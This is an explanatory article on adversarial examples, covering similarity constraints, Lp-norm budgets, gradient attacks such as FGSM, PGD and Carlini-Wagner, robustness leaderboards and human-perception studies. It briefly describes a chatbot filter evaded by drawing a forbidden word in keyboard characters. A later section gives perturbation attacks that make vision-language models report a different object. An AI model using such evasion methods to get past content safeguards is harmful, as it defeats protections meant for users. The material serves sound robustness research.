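# How attackers choose a transformation that keeps adversarial examples similar to the original

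## Adversarial examples and the requirement of similarity

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In most research, it is an altered copy of an input that the model handles correctly. For example, an attacker might add noise too faint to see to a photograph of a pig, causing an image-recognition network to label it an airliner. The altered photograph must still show a pig, because otherwise a different label may be correct and the attacker has exposed no error. Much of designing an attack is therefore choosing a kind of change, and a limit on that change, so that the altered input still counts as the same thing.

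### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier is a function F that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, x is a list of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel (three numbers per pixel in colour), and F(x) might be "cat". A neural network computes a score for every label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores depend on many internal numbers, called weights, and training finds good values for them.

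The loss, L, measures how wrong a model is on an example whose correct label, y, is known. It is close to zero when the model puts nearly all its confidence on y and grows as confidence shifts to other labels. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per weight. Each slope is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent trains the model by moving every weight a small step against its slope and repeating this over many examples.

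*Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) explains that an attack can use almost the same calculation as training. The attacker holds the weights fixed and computes the slopes for the input instead, which show how the loss would change if each pixel were a little brighter. Changing the pixels in the direction that raises the loss makes the model more wrong about this one image. Researchers call this an evasion attack, which means an attack on a trained model in use that changes its input rather than its training data.

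Adversarial examples are older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces early cases to 1988 and credits two groups with showing in 2004 that attackers could fool the linear classifiers in spam filters. Two teams independently developed the gradient-based form in 2013.

In computer security, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented at a conference in 2013) considers a detector that gives each file a score g(x), positive for malicious and negative for legitimate. The attacker looks for the file with the lowest score within a maximum distance d_max of the original. The attacker aims for a score well below zero because the detector's operator could catch a file that barely evades it by shifting the threshold slightly. The paper tests this attack on malicious PDF files, with detectors that count keywords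 in the file's structure. Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding one is easy, so the paper allows only additions, and d_max is the number of keywords the attacker can add. Five to ten additions almost always got a file past a linear support vector machine, a standard classifier of the period.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which dealt with images. They searched for the smallest pixel changes that would make a network give an image a label they had chosen. They found such changes for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and the changes were hard to see. Many of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data. The direction of the pixel changes evidently matters much more than their size. Random noise heavy enough to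 make handwritten digits barely readable still left a network right about half the time, whereas calculated changes with roughly a sixteenth of the spread reduced its accuracy to zero.

### The general problem

Both attacks, and most later ones, fit one template. Let T(x; θ) be a transformation function: a rule that turns the original input x into an altered one, with adjustable parameters θ. The attacker's problem is then to

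find the θ that maximises L(F(T(x; θ)), y), while T(x; θ) stays similar to x.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) wrote their attack this way in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*. Their attack rotates and shifts images, so θ consists of an angle and two distances. The faint noise on the pig is an additive perturbation, T(x; δ) = x + δ, in which every pixel value gets its own parameter.

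An attacker who uses the template must choose a transformation, a similarity constraint (the condition an altered input must meet to count as the same as the original), and a way of searching for θ. The choice of transformation largely determines the search method. An additive perturbation of a 299-by-299-pixel colour image has 268,203 parameters, one for each value in the image. That is too many to try every combination, so attackers usually follow the gradient. Rotation with shifting has only three parameters, so Engstrom and colleagues could try 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, a total of 775 versions of each image, and check whether the model got any of them wrong. They also ran a faster search that draws a handful of settings at random and keeps the one on which the model does worst.

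The template fixes a limit on the size of the change and maximises the error. Szegedy and colleagues, among others, instead chose a wrong answer and minimised the size of the change needed to produce it. Their version finds the distance to the nearest mistake, while the template finds how much damage is possible within the limit. Both preserve similarity to the original by keeping the change small.

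### Why the constraint is indispensable

Suppose the original is a photograph of a cat, so that y is "cat", and the attacker may change it in any way. The easiest option is to replace it with a photograph of a dog. The model correctly answers "dog", but the loss is very high because y is still "cat", the label of the original input. Without its constraint, the formula would count this as a complete success. The loss can be high both when the model is fooled and when it is right about a new image, so the constraint is needed to rule out the second case.

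*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) treats changing an image enough to alter its meaning, like tampering with the model's weights, as something an unconstrained attacker could do but no defence against adversarial examples is meant to stop.

A milder version of the cat-and-dog swap can happen gradually. Before turning to PDFs, Biggio and colleagues tested their method by altering a handwritten 3 so that a classifier would read it as a 7. In one run they added a term that draws the altered input towards known examples of the other class, and after 500 steps the image closely resembled a mixture of a 3 and a 7. Such imitation doesn't hurt an attacker with a malicious PDF, because the exploit inside still runs. But a digit is defined by its shape, so a 3 that is changed far enough towards a 7 becomes a 7. The method limited the total change in grey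 level throughout, but the limit allowed about as much change as turning twenty black pixels white.

What the attacker actually needs is agreement among people about what the input is. Hosseini and Poovendran, in *Semantic Adversarial Examples*, state this directly. Writing Ω for the human visual system, they ask for an image x* such that

Ω(x*) = Ω(x) and F(x*) ≠ F(x).

Under this definition, an example is adversarial if a person sees the same object but the model gives a different answer, regardless of the size of the change. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) generalises Ω to an "oracle", which is whatever process generates the true labels for a task. For images, the oracle is often a group of human annotators.

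This definition seems right, but nobody can compute it. There is no formula for Ω, and an attack that examines hundreds of candidates per image cannot show each one to a panel of people. Researchers can ask people afterwards, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) did in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They counted a digit's label as changed when more than 70 per cent of their human labellers agreed on a new one. But during the search, the attacker needs a substitute that a computer can evaluate.

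Tramèr and colleagues prove that building a perfect measure of similarity is as hard as building a perfect classifier. If a distance placed any picture of a cat closer to every other cat than to any dog, and likewise for all the other classes, one could keep a labelled picture of each class and correctly classify any new picture by giving it the label of the nearest. So anyone who had such a measure would also have a classifier that no adversarial example could fool. The result concerns measures that agree with human labels everywhere. A measure that is reliable only for small changes around ordinary inputs may be much easier to find, and attackers rely on measures of this kind.

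A limit that poorly approximates similarity also harms adversarial training, in which the defender trains the model on inputs altered to raise its error but labeled as the originals were. If the limit is loose enough to let a 3 be changed into a 5, the model learns to label some 5s as 3s.

### Two ways of imposing similarity

An attacker can keep an adversarial example similar to the original by limiting the distance between them. In the notation of Carlini and colleagues, the altered input x′ is acceptable if D(x, x′) ≤ ε, where D measures the difference and ε, the budget, is the largest difference allowed. For images, D is usually an Lp norm, one of a family of measures of a change's size. In one common version, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Other kinds of data need other measures. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the distance should reflect how difficult or damaging a change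 is for the attacker, and give the example of a spammer who can alter only a limited number of words before the message loses its meaning. All such limits depend on the assumption that a small change under D leaves the true label unchanged.

Attackers can instead choose a transformation that people are thought to be able to ignore when recognising an image, and limit its parameters. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly 10 per cent of the image's width or height. They did not measure the distance between the original and transformed images, which would often have been large, because a slight rotation can change nearly every pixel while the scene looks much the same. Hosseini and Poovendran kept the brightness of each pixel fixed but allowed any hue, because people recognise objects mainly by shape.

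A limit on distance fails when the distance measure doesn't match human judgements of similarity, whatever transformation produced the change. If attackers instead limit the transformation's parameters, such as the angle of a rotation, they can still change the meaning of some inputs. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog when turned upside down, but a 6 becomes a 9, so a range of angles that is safe for one dataset may be unsafe for another.

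For an additive perturbation, a limit on the parameters is also a limit on the distance from the original, because the difference between x + δ and x is δ. This is probably one reason why work on images relied on a single notion of "small" for years. When the transformation T is a rotation or a change of colour, the attacker has to specify whether the limit applies to the parameters or to the distance.

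### Looking the same and meaning the same

Papers on adversarial examples use "similar" in two senses, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) name separately in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. A change is indistinguishable if a person comparing the altered input with the original cannot tell them apart. It is content-preserving if the content stays the same, even if the change is obvious. The condition Ω(x*) = Ω(x) requires only this sameness of content, called semantic similarity.

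Their example is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The viewers are on the pirate's side and will tolerate odd cropping or a thick border as long as they can follow the fight. They don't compare the stream with the original broadcast, so the pirate would gain nothing by making the changes invisible. Attackers of a commercial phishing-page detector seem to have reasoned the same way. NIST reports that Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 adversarial examples from that system and found simple cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. With text, attackers can change the appearance even more while keeping the meaning. NIST describes an attack in which a forbidden word, drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters, gets past a chatbot that refuses the same word in plain English.

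Neither sense of similarity quite fits software. A malicious program must still do its harm after it is changed, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, the size of the change may not matter.

### What the attacker wants and knows

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants any wrong label, so they maximise the loss on the true label y. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a specific wrong label t and minimises L(F(T(x; θ)), t). If the target for a cat image is "dog", for example, the attack fails if the model predicts "fox". Biggio and Roli call these error-generic and error-specific evasion in *Wild Patterns* (2017). With only two classes, the two attacks are equivalent because there is only one wrong label. A malware author wants the detector to classify malware as harmless, and has no use for making it flag harmless programs.

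An attacker's access to the model determines which search methods they can use. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals fully and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker sees at most its outputs, which some services return as a score for each class and others as only the final label. NIST uses "gray-box" for the cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the design of a network but not its weights. Grid search and random search need only the outputs, so transformations with few parameters are attractive to an attacker who can't see the model's internals. Such an attacker can also train a substitute model and attack that. Biggio and colleagues trained a substitute on 100 sample files, which they labelled by querying the real detector. Their basic attack then evaded the detector only slightly less often than it did with full knowledge.

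Researchers test defences mostly against white-box attackers. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason, which is that full access allows the strongest attacks and therefore the most accurate measurement. Carlini and colleagues add an old principle from cryptography that a defender should not rely on keeping the method secret.

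A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, and it includes the similarity constraint. Researchers usually measure a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This figure means little without the threat model. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that success rates from different threat models cannot be compared directly, and Engstrom and colleagues found that making a model resistant to small pixel changes did not make it resistant to rotation. Carlini and colleagues hold that attacks, too, must be judged against the stated threat model. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size under one measure, an attack that succeeds under another measure may show that the defence is of little practical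 use, but it does not disprove their claim.

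## Additive perturbations bounded by a norm

Most research on adversarial images uses additive perturbations, x + δ, and keeps the Lp norm of δ, written ‖δ‖ₚ, within a budget ε:

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε.

Researchers call the set of perturbations that meet this condition a ball of radius ε, although it is round only when p = 2. The altered image must also be valid, so every value of x + δ has to stay between 0 (dark) and 1 (full brightness). Image files usually store this range as whole numbers from 0 to 255.

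### What L0, L2 and L∞ permit

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, give the general formula

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

and build attacks for the three versions in common use. With p = 2 the formula gives ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows, the largest entry comes to dominate the sum, and L∞ is simply the size of that entry. L0 counts the entries that are not zero. Strictly speaking it is not a norm, since doubling every change leaves the count as it was, but the name has stuck.

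The three limits allow very different changes. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, have 32 by 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 values in all. An L∞ limit of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps, about 3 per cent of the range. An L2 limit of 0.5 restricts the overall size of the change, so the attacker can move one value by half the range or all 3,072 by about 0.009, a little over two brightness steps. An L0 limit of 20 pixels lets the attacker change 20 pixels to any colour but leaves the other 1,004 untouched. (For colour images, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed if any of its three values differs.) An L∞ attack therefore tends to leave faint grain over the whole picture, while an L0 attack can leave a few glaring dots that don't hide the object.

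Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, give a reason for preferring L∞. An 8-bit image discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the pixel range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to them. The argument is sound but covers only the smallest bounds, and researchers routinely use 4/255, 8/255 or 16/255. Very large bounds don't keep the images similar. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, can turn any image into a uniform grey square. An earlier paper had reported 70 per cent accuracy at a bound of 0.7, which no classifier could achieve against a competent attacker.

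### How tiny changes add up

A linear classifier shows why such small changes can have a large effect. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant to get a score, w·x + b. It outputs "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs and every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative. An L∞ budget of ε = 8/255 lets the attacker change each input value by up to about 0.0314.

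Adding δ changes the score by w·δ. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts the full ε from each value with a positive weight and adds it to each value with a negative weight. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.0003, but all 3,072 changes together lower it by about 0.96. In general, the score falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, here 30.72.

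Now suppose the attacker picks the direction of each change by tossing a coin. Every value still moves by exactly 8/255, but about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The average shift is zero and its standard deviation is 0.01 × 0.0314 × √3,072, or about 0.017. An image with a score of 0.5 would fall to −0.46 under the aligned perturbation and become a "dog". Under random noise of the same size it would almost certainly stay between 0.45 and 0.55. (Both figures assume that no value runs into 0 or 1.)

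The aligned shift grows in proportion to the number of inputs, n, while the random shift grows in proportion to √n. Their ratio is therefore √n, which is about 55 here and over 500 for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. This is also why Szegedy and colleagues found that strong random noise did less damage than faint calculated changes.

Against the same classifier, an attacker with an L2 bound shifts the score most by changing each value in proportion to its weight. The shift is then ε‖w‖₂, or about 0.28 at ε = 0.5. If an L0 bound allows changes to 20 pixels, the shift is at most 0.60, and it reaches 0.60 only if all 60 values in those pixels start at the opposite end of their range from where the attacker moves them.

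Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument against the common view at the time, that adversarial examples arise because deep networks are so strongly non-linear. Networks are built largely from linear pieces, because those are easier to train. As a check, they trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6 per cent of ordinary digits and 99 per cent of those with an aligned perturbation of ε = 0.25, though the perturbation bore no visible relation to the difference between a 3 and a 7. They also trained a neural network on digits with random noise of ±ε added to each pixel. It still misclassified 86.2 per cent of adversarial digits, hardly better than the 89.4 per cent for a network without that training. A network trained on adversarial digits misclassified 17.9 per cent.

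### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a neural network there is no single list of weights to align with, but the gradient of the loss with respect to the input plays the same part. The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes that gradient once, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

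δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(F(x), y)).

The method can ignore the size of each slope because an L∞ limit applies to each value separately. Changing one value doesn't reduce how much another can change, so even a value with a very slight slope is worth changing by the full amount allowed. If the model is linear, as in logistic regression, no perturbation within the limit is more effective. For a deep network the method is an approximation, since it assumes that the slope at x stays the same across the whole distance ε.

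Carlini and Wagner stress that the method was designed for speed. Adversarial training needs fresh adversarial examples throughout training, and the optimisation Szegedy and colleagues used was too slow for this to be practical.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

When the loss function is curved, an attacker does better by taking short steps and recomputing the gradient after each one. Projected gradient descent does this, and Mądry and colleagues made it the standard attack. It descends the negative of the loss, which increases the loss. For an L∞ budget, it runs as follows.

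1. Choose a random starting perturbation, with each entry of δ between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, x + δ.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
4. Clip to the ball: set any entry of δ that has passed ε or −ε back to that limit.
5. Clip to valid pixel values: set any value of x + δ below 0 or above 1 back to 0 or 1.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

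Suppose that, on the 0–255 scale, ε is 8, α is 2 and a pixel starts at 250. The ball allows values from 242 to 258, but the valid range lowers the upper limit to 255. If the pixel has reached 254 and the slope is positive, the next step raises it to 256 and clipping returns it to 255.

Taking several small steps instead of one makes an attack much more effective against the network it targets. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked an image classifier, ResNet-50, with ε = 16/255. One step fooled it on 49.2 per cent of images, and ten smaller steps, starting from the original image, fooled it on 99.6 per cent. The gain did not carry over to a different network, VGG-16, which the one-step images fooled more often (54.6 per cent against 36.5). A one-step test can also overstate the robustness of a defended model. In 2017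 Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained against the multi-step attack with ε = 8/255. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the one-step method and 45.8 per cent under 20 steps.

Attackers use a random start because the loss has many separate peaks, and a climb from a single point may get stuck on a low one, as *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) explains. They often run the procedure several times and keep the best result. To see how much this could help, Mądry and colleagues started from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they reached were far apart but had nearly the same height, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent. This has held up well for their own CIFAR-10 model, since a later and stronger set of attacks lowered its accuracy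 only to about 44 per cent.

### The smallest change: the Carlini–Wagner formulation

Carlini and Wagner instead look, as Szegedy and colleagues had, for the smallest change that produces a wrong label t of the attacker's choosing. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) restates their problem as

minimise D(x, x + δ) such that F(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ,

where D is the L0, L2 or L∞ distance. The awkward part is the condition on the label. A label jumps from one value to another, so it has no slope for the attacker to follow. Carlini and Wagner replace it with a function that does have one:

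f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for label i. The inner difference shows how far the target label trails its strongest rival, and it turns negative once the target leads. The attacker sets κ to decide how large a lead is enough; at κ = 0 a bare win will do. For L2, the problem then becomes

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ).

The constant c sets how much weight the attacker gives to reaching the target label relative to keeping the change small. If c is too small, the optimal solution barely changes the image and the attack fails, while if c is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. The attacker therefore solves the problem repeatedly to find the smallest c that still yields the target label. Szegedy and colleagues had used a similar formulation with an ordinary training loss in place of f, but Carlini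 and Wagner compared several objectives and found that the choice strongly affected how well the attack worked.

They also avoid clipping, which can cause problems for some optimisers, by writing each pixel value as ½(tanh v + 1) and searching over v. This expression lies between 0 and 1 for any v.

Carlini and Wagner mainly targeted defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first. It had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but the new attacks succeeded on every image under all three norms. The defence had stopped particular search methods from finding adversarial examples without removing the examples themselves. Carlini and Wagner conclude more generally that an attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, which is useless if the attack is weak; a lower bound requires a proof.

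### Why this family became the standard

Additive perturbations are appealing partly because they can change each feature independently. A rotation changes all the pixels according to one angle, whereas an additive perturbation can produce any image near the original. A model that withstands all of these perturbations has therefore passed a demanding test of its behaviour near that image.

The L2 and L∞ balls are also convex, meaning that a blend of two allowed perturbations is itself allowed. If a step takes the attack outside the ball, returning to the nearest allowed point (projection) takes very little computation. For L∞, this is the clipping in step 4 above. For L2, the attacker shrinks δ until its length is ε. The set allowed by an L0 limit is not convex, because if one perturbation changes only the first pixel and another changes only the second, their average changes both and may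 exceed the limit. Search methods for L0 are therefore less settled. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (November 2026) compares a new L0 attack with an established ensemble of attacks on CIFAR-10 models. The new attack broke 455 cases that the ensemble missed, and the ensemble broke 263 that the new attack missed.

One can also prove that no allowed perturbation will change how an image is classified. In the linear example, this is true of any image with a score above 0.96, because no allowed perturbation can move the score by more than that. For a deep network, one can start with the range of values each pixel may take and calculate, layer by layer, a range that must contain each later value. These ranges tend to grow too wide to prove anything unless training has kept them narrow. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website that reproduces a leaderboard from about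 2024, lists one CIFAR-10 model trained for this purpose. At 8/255, 32.24 per cent of test images are proved robust and 32.64 per cent withstand the attacks tried, so the true robust accuracy lies between those figures. The training greatly reduces accuracy on unaltered images, of which the model classifies only 44.73 per cent correctly.

Finally, a norm and a budget can be stated in one line, and groups that use the same norm and budget can compare their results. These advantages have little to do with human vision. Carlini and Wagner wrote that no distance is a perfect measure of perceptual similarity, and Mądry and colleagues left better measures to future research. The standard persisted even though norms are sometimes poor measures of similarity, and even though resistance to small pixel changes does not carry over to rotation.

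### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard set up in 2020, began with the L∞ and L2 norms because researchers had studied them most. It tests models with AutoAttack, which *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes as a combination of four attacks: two variants of projected gradient descent with different losses, a targeted attack called FAB, and a black-box attack called Square. Nearly all the models in *Beyond Accuracy* that were not trained for robustness fell below 10 per cent accuracy under AutoAttack. RobustBench's ordinary CIFAR-10 model classifies 94.78 per cent of unaltered images correctly, but 0.00 per cent under attack with perturbations bounded by 8/255.

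*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard et al., 2024) added a filter to the leading adversarially trained networks. When an internal value is close to its average over the training data, the filter replaces it with that average, which removes small variations that an attacker could exploit. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed the leaderboard in July 2026 and found these models still in first place in all four categories, with no entries newer than 2024. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes of small images, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes of larger photographs.

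| Dataset and limit | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy | Previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 42.67% |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 59.56% |
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 84.97% |

The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 65.87 per cent in late 2020, and it rose by less than ten points over the next four years. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained networks of many sizes on varying amounts of data and extrapolated from the results. They predict that robust accuracy will plateau near 90 per cent. They estimate that human performance is roughly the same, since some images within the budget no longer fit their original label. Reaching that level with existing methods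 would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of the time.

Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unperturbed images. Bunzel compared the robust models with conventionally trained networks of the same or similar design and found an average loss of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100.

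The leaderboard figures are upper bounds on robustness in Carlini and Wagner's sense, and they can be loose for unusual defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examines one such defence on CIFAR-100. AutoAttack succeeded against it at most 52 per cent of the time, but an attack adapted to the defence, using only known techniques, succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time.

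### Vision-language models at 4/255 and below

Vision-language models, which answer questions in words about images or video, also seemed robust to small budgets at first. Earlier attacks that tried to make such a model perceive a different picture had little success at 4/255 or less, but *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar, September 2026) showed that those attacks had been too weak.

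They tested two open models, Qwen3-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, with full white-box access. Each of 469 trials paired a source image with a target image of a different object, and the attack altered the source so that the model would report the target. To count as a success, the model had to identify the target as the main object, answer that it was present and answer that the source object was not. This is much harder than causing any wrong label, so the rates are not comparable with those on RobustBench.

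| L∞ budget, images | Qwen3-VL, full success | Qwen2.5-VL, full success | Qwen3-VL, target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, target confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7% | 6.8% | 35.0% | 38.8% |
| 4/255 | 38.2% | 33.0% | 80.6% | 79.5% |
| 8/255 | 64.4% | 66.1% | 98.3% | 96.4% |

The models began to report the target well before they stopped reporting the source. In between, they often merged the two into one plausible scene. In one full success, Qwen3-VL still described the target's tabby cat as lying on the sunlit stone steps from the source photograph.

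Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on 128 pairs of videos, using only Qwen3-VL. It fully succeeded in 35.9 per cent of cases with a budget of 1/255, which lets each pixel value change by at most one brightness step. The same budget almost never worked on still images, though some of the gap may be because the videos came from a different dataset. Another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged all the answers, and Zhang and colleagues did not check its verdicts against human ones. The attack failed to converge on a third model, LLaVA-1.5, within the number of steps they allowed. They fed the altered files directly to the models, so the rates do not show whether such faint changes would survive compression or resizing.

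## Where norms and human judgement disagree

A small norm may be neither necessary nor sufficient for an image to look like the original. It is unnecessary if some images that are far from the original under the norm still look the same. Attackers who insist on a small norm then miss usable attacks, and defences built around a small norm do not protect against those attacks. A small norm is insufficient if some images within the allowed distance look different or show something else altogether.

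### One row of pixels

Both failures appear in an image of just eight pixels, which shows a bright object, two pixels wide, on a dark background.

| Change | Resulting row | L∞ | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 0.2 0.2 0.8 0.8 0.2 0.2 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Shift by one pixel | 0.2 0.2 0.2 0.2 0.8 0.8 0.2 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Noise of ±0.1 | 0.3 0.1 0.3 0.7 0.9 0.1 0.3 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Brightening by 0.1 | 0.3 0.3 0.3 0.9 0.9 0.3 0.3 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
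| Flattening to average grey | 0.35 in every pixel | 0.45 | 0.73 |

The shifted row still shows the same object, yet the shift is the largest change in the table under both norms. It is even larger than flattening, which erases the object. Any L∞ or L2 budget that allows the shift therefore also allows a blank row.

The noise and the brightening also have the same norms, although the noise adds grain and the brightening looks like stronger lighting. Their norms would match for any other value of p too, because an Lp norm depends only on the sizes of the individual changes, not their signs or positions, and here all eight have size 0.1.

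Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether the position of a change affects how easily people notice it. The 42 participants who passed attention checks increased the strength of a change to a photograph until they could just notice it. One version of a cat photograph changed 288 red values scattered at random, and another changed 288 red values around the eyes. Lp norms ignore position, so if people judged by any of them, they would have noticed both changes at the same strength. The median participant noticed the scattered change at 62 brightness steps and the change around the eyes at 37. Sen and colleagues also reviewed 27 widely cited papers that used pixel norms in attacks. Half used the norms because other papers had, and none gave evidence that the norms match human perception.

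### Small norms that mislead people

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, examined both failures. To show that similarity does not require a small norm, they compared the original and altered versions of two small photographs from Engstrom and colleagues' work on rotation and shifting. The altered photographs still plainly showed a dog and a horse, but in each at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed. The L2 distance from the original was at least 15.83 out of a possible 55.43, and the L∞ distance was at least 0.87 out of 1.

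Three online studies, one each for L0, L2 and L∞, tested whether a small norm is enough to ensure that two images are similar. The 399 participants were split into separate groups that saw either the original or the altered version of an image and chose one of ten labels for it. The studies used labels rather than similarity ratings because images can be similar in many ways, but if the two groups named different objects, the images were clearly not similar.

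Each participant saw 25 images from one of three conditions: unaltered images, images altered to fool a neural network but not people, or images altered to fool both. The images in the last two conditions were about equally far from the originals. The networks were Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained models, which were among the most robust available.

| Study | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
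|---|---|---|---|
| L0, 4 to 5% of pixels (handwritten digits) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 = 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞ = 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The table gives the average accuracy of the human participants. For L0, a member of the team edited 75 digits by hand, using feedback from the network and changing as few pixels as possible. The edits changed 4.48 per cent of the pixels on average, slightly less than the 4.90 per cent that an automatic attack needed to fool only the network. Participants were nearly as confident about the edited digits as about the originals (4.19 against 4.47 out of 5), so they evidently saw clear digits of another class.

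With the CIFAR-10 images, people's confidence fell to about 3 out of 5 in the last condition for both norms, so many of these images probably confused people rather than convincing them they were seeing something else. Even the L∞ attack aimed only at the network made people significantly less accurate.

The budgets in the CIFAR-10 studies were large by later standards. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual RobustBench limit of 0.5, and an L∞ distance of 0.1 is about three times 8/255. Sharif and colleagues chose the L2 distance by trial because they found no published limit. They accept that people might not be fooled at smaller distances, and that other datasets and networks might give different results. They also point out that choosing the same label is only one kind of similarity. A security guard looking for signs of tampering might notice a change that does not change the label.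 Their results also do not show that earlier adversarial examples were visible to people, since an attack may produce images much less altered than the worst its budget allows.

### When the true class changes but the model's answer does not

Tramèr and colleagues study the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example, which they call an invariance-based adversarial example. With Ω again standing for human judgement, it is an altered input x* within the budget such that

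Ω(x*) ≠ Ω(x) and F(x*) = F(x).

For example, changing 20 pixels can turn a handwritten 3 into a 5 that a robust model still labels 3.

To make such images, the researchers wrote a program that takes a digit and finds the closest training digit of another class, after small rotations and shifts to align them. For L0, the program groups the pixels that differ between the two images into clusters and copies only some of the clusters onto the original. For L∞, it uses the full budget of 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

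Forty people then labelled the results. The L0 program changed the label people gave to 55 of 100 digits, and it altered about 26 pixels on average when it succeeded. The L∞ program changed 21 per cent of labels with a budget of 0.3 and 37 per cent with a budget of 0.4. Editing by hand with a budget of 0.4 changed 88 per cent.

On the images whose class had changed, models trained or designed to be robust agreed with the new human label less often than an undefended model did. For the L0 images, the undefended model agreed 80 per cent of the time, and five robust models agreed between 27 and 58 per cent of the time. Some of those five had been built for norms other than L0. But one defence with a measured robust accuracy of 60 per cent at L∞ = 0.4 agreed with people on only 8 per cent of the images made within that same limit.

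A model can be proven robust and still disagree with people about an image's label. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified accuracy of 87 per cent at 0.4, meaning that its robustness to changes of up to that size is proven for 87 per cent of the test digits. On the 100 images the program made within that limit, the model gave the original label 96 per cent of the time but matched the human label only 63 per cent of the time. On the images edited by hand, it matched the human label 12 per cent of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees that the model keeps the original image's label, which is now wrong for many of these images.

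### Why no single radius works

Tramèr and colleagues argue that changing the budget cannot fix a mismatch between the norm and human judgement. Let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives an image a new true class. When the norm and human judgement don't match, some image farther away than ε* may still belong to the original class. A model made robust only up to ε* can misclassify that image, but a model made robust beyond ε* will give the old label to an image whose class has changed.

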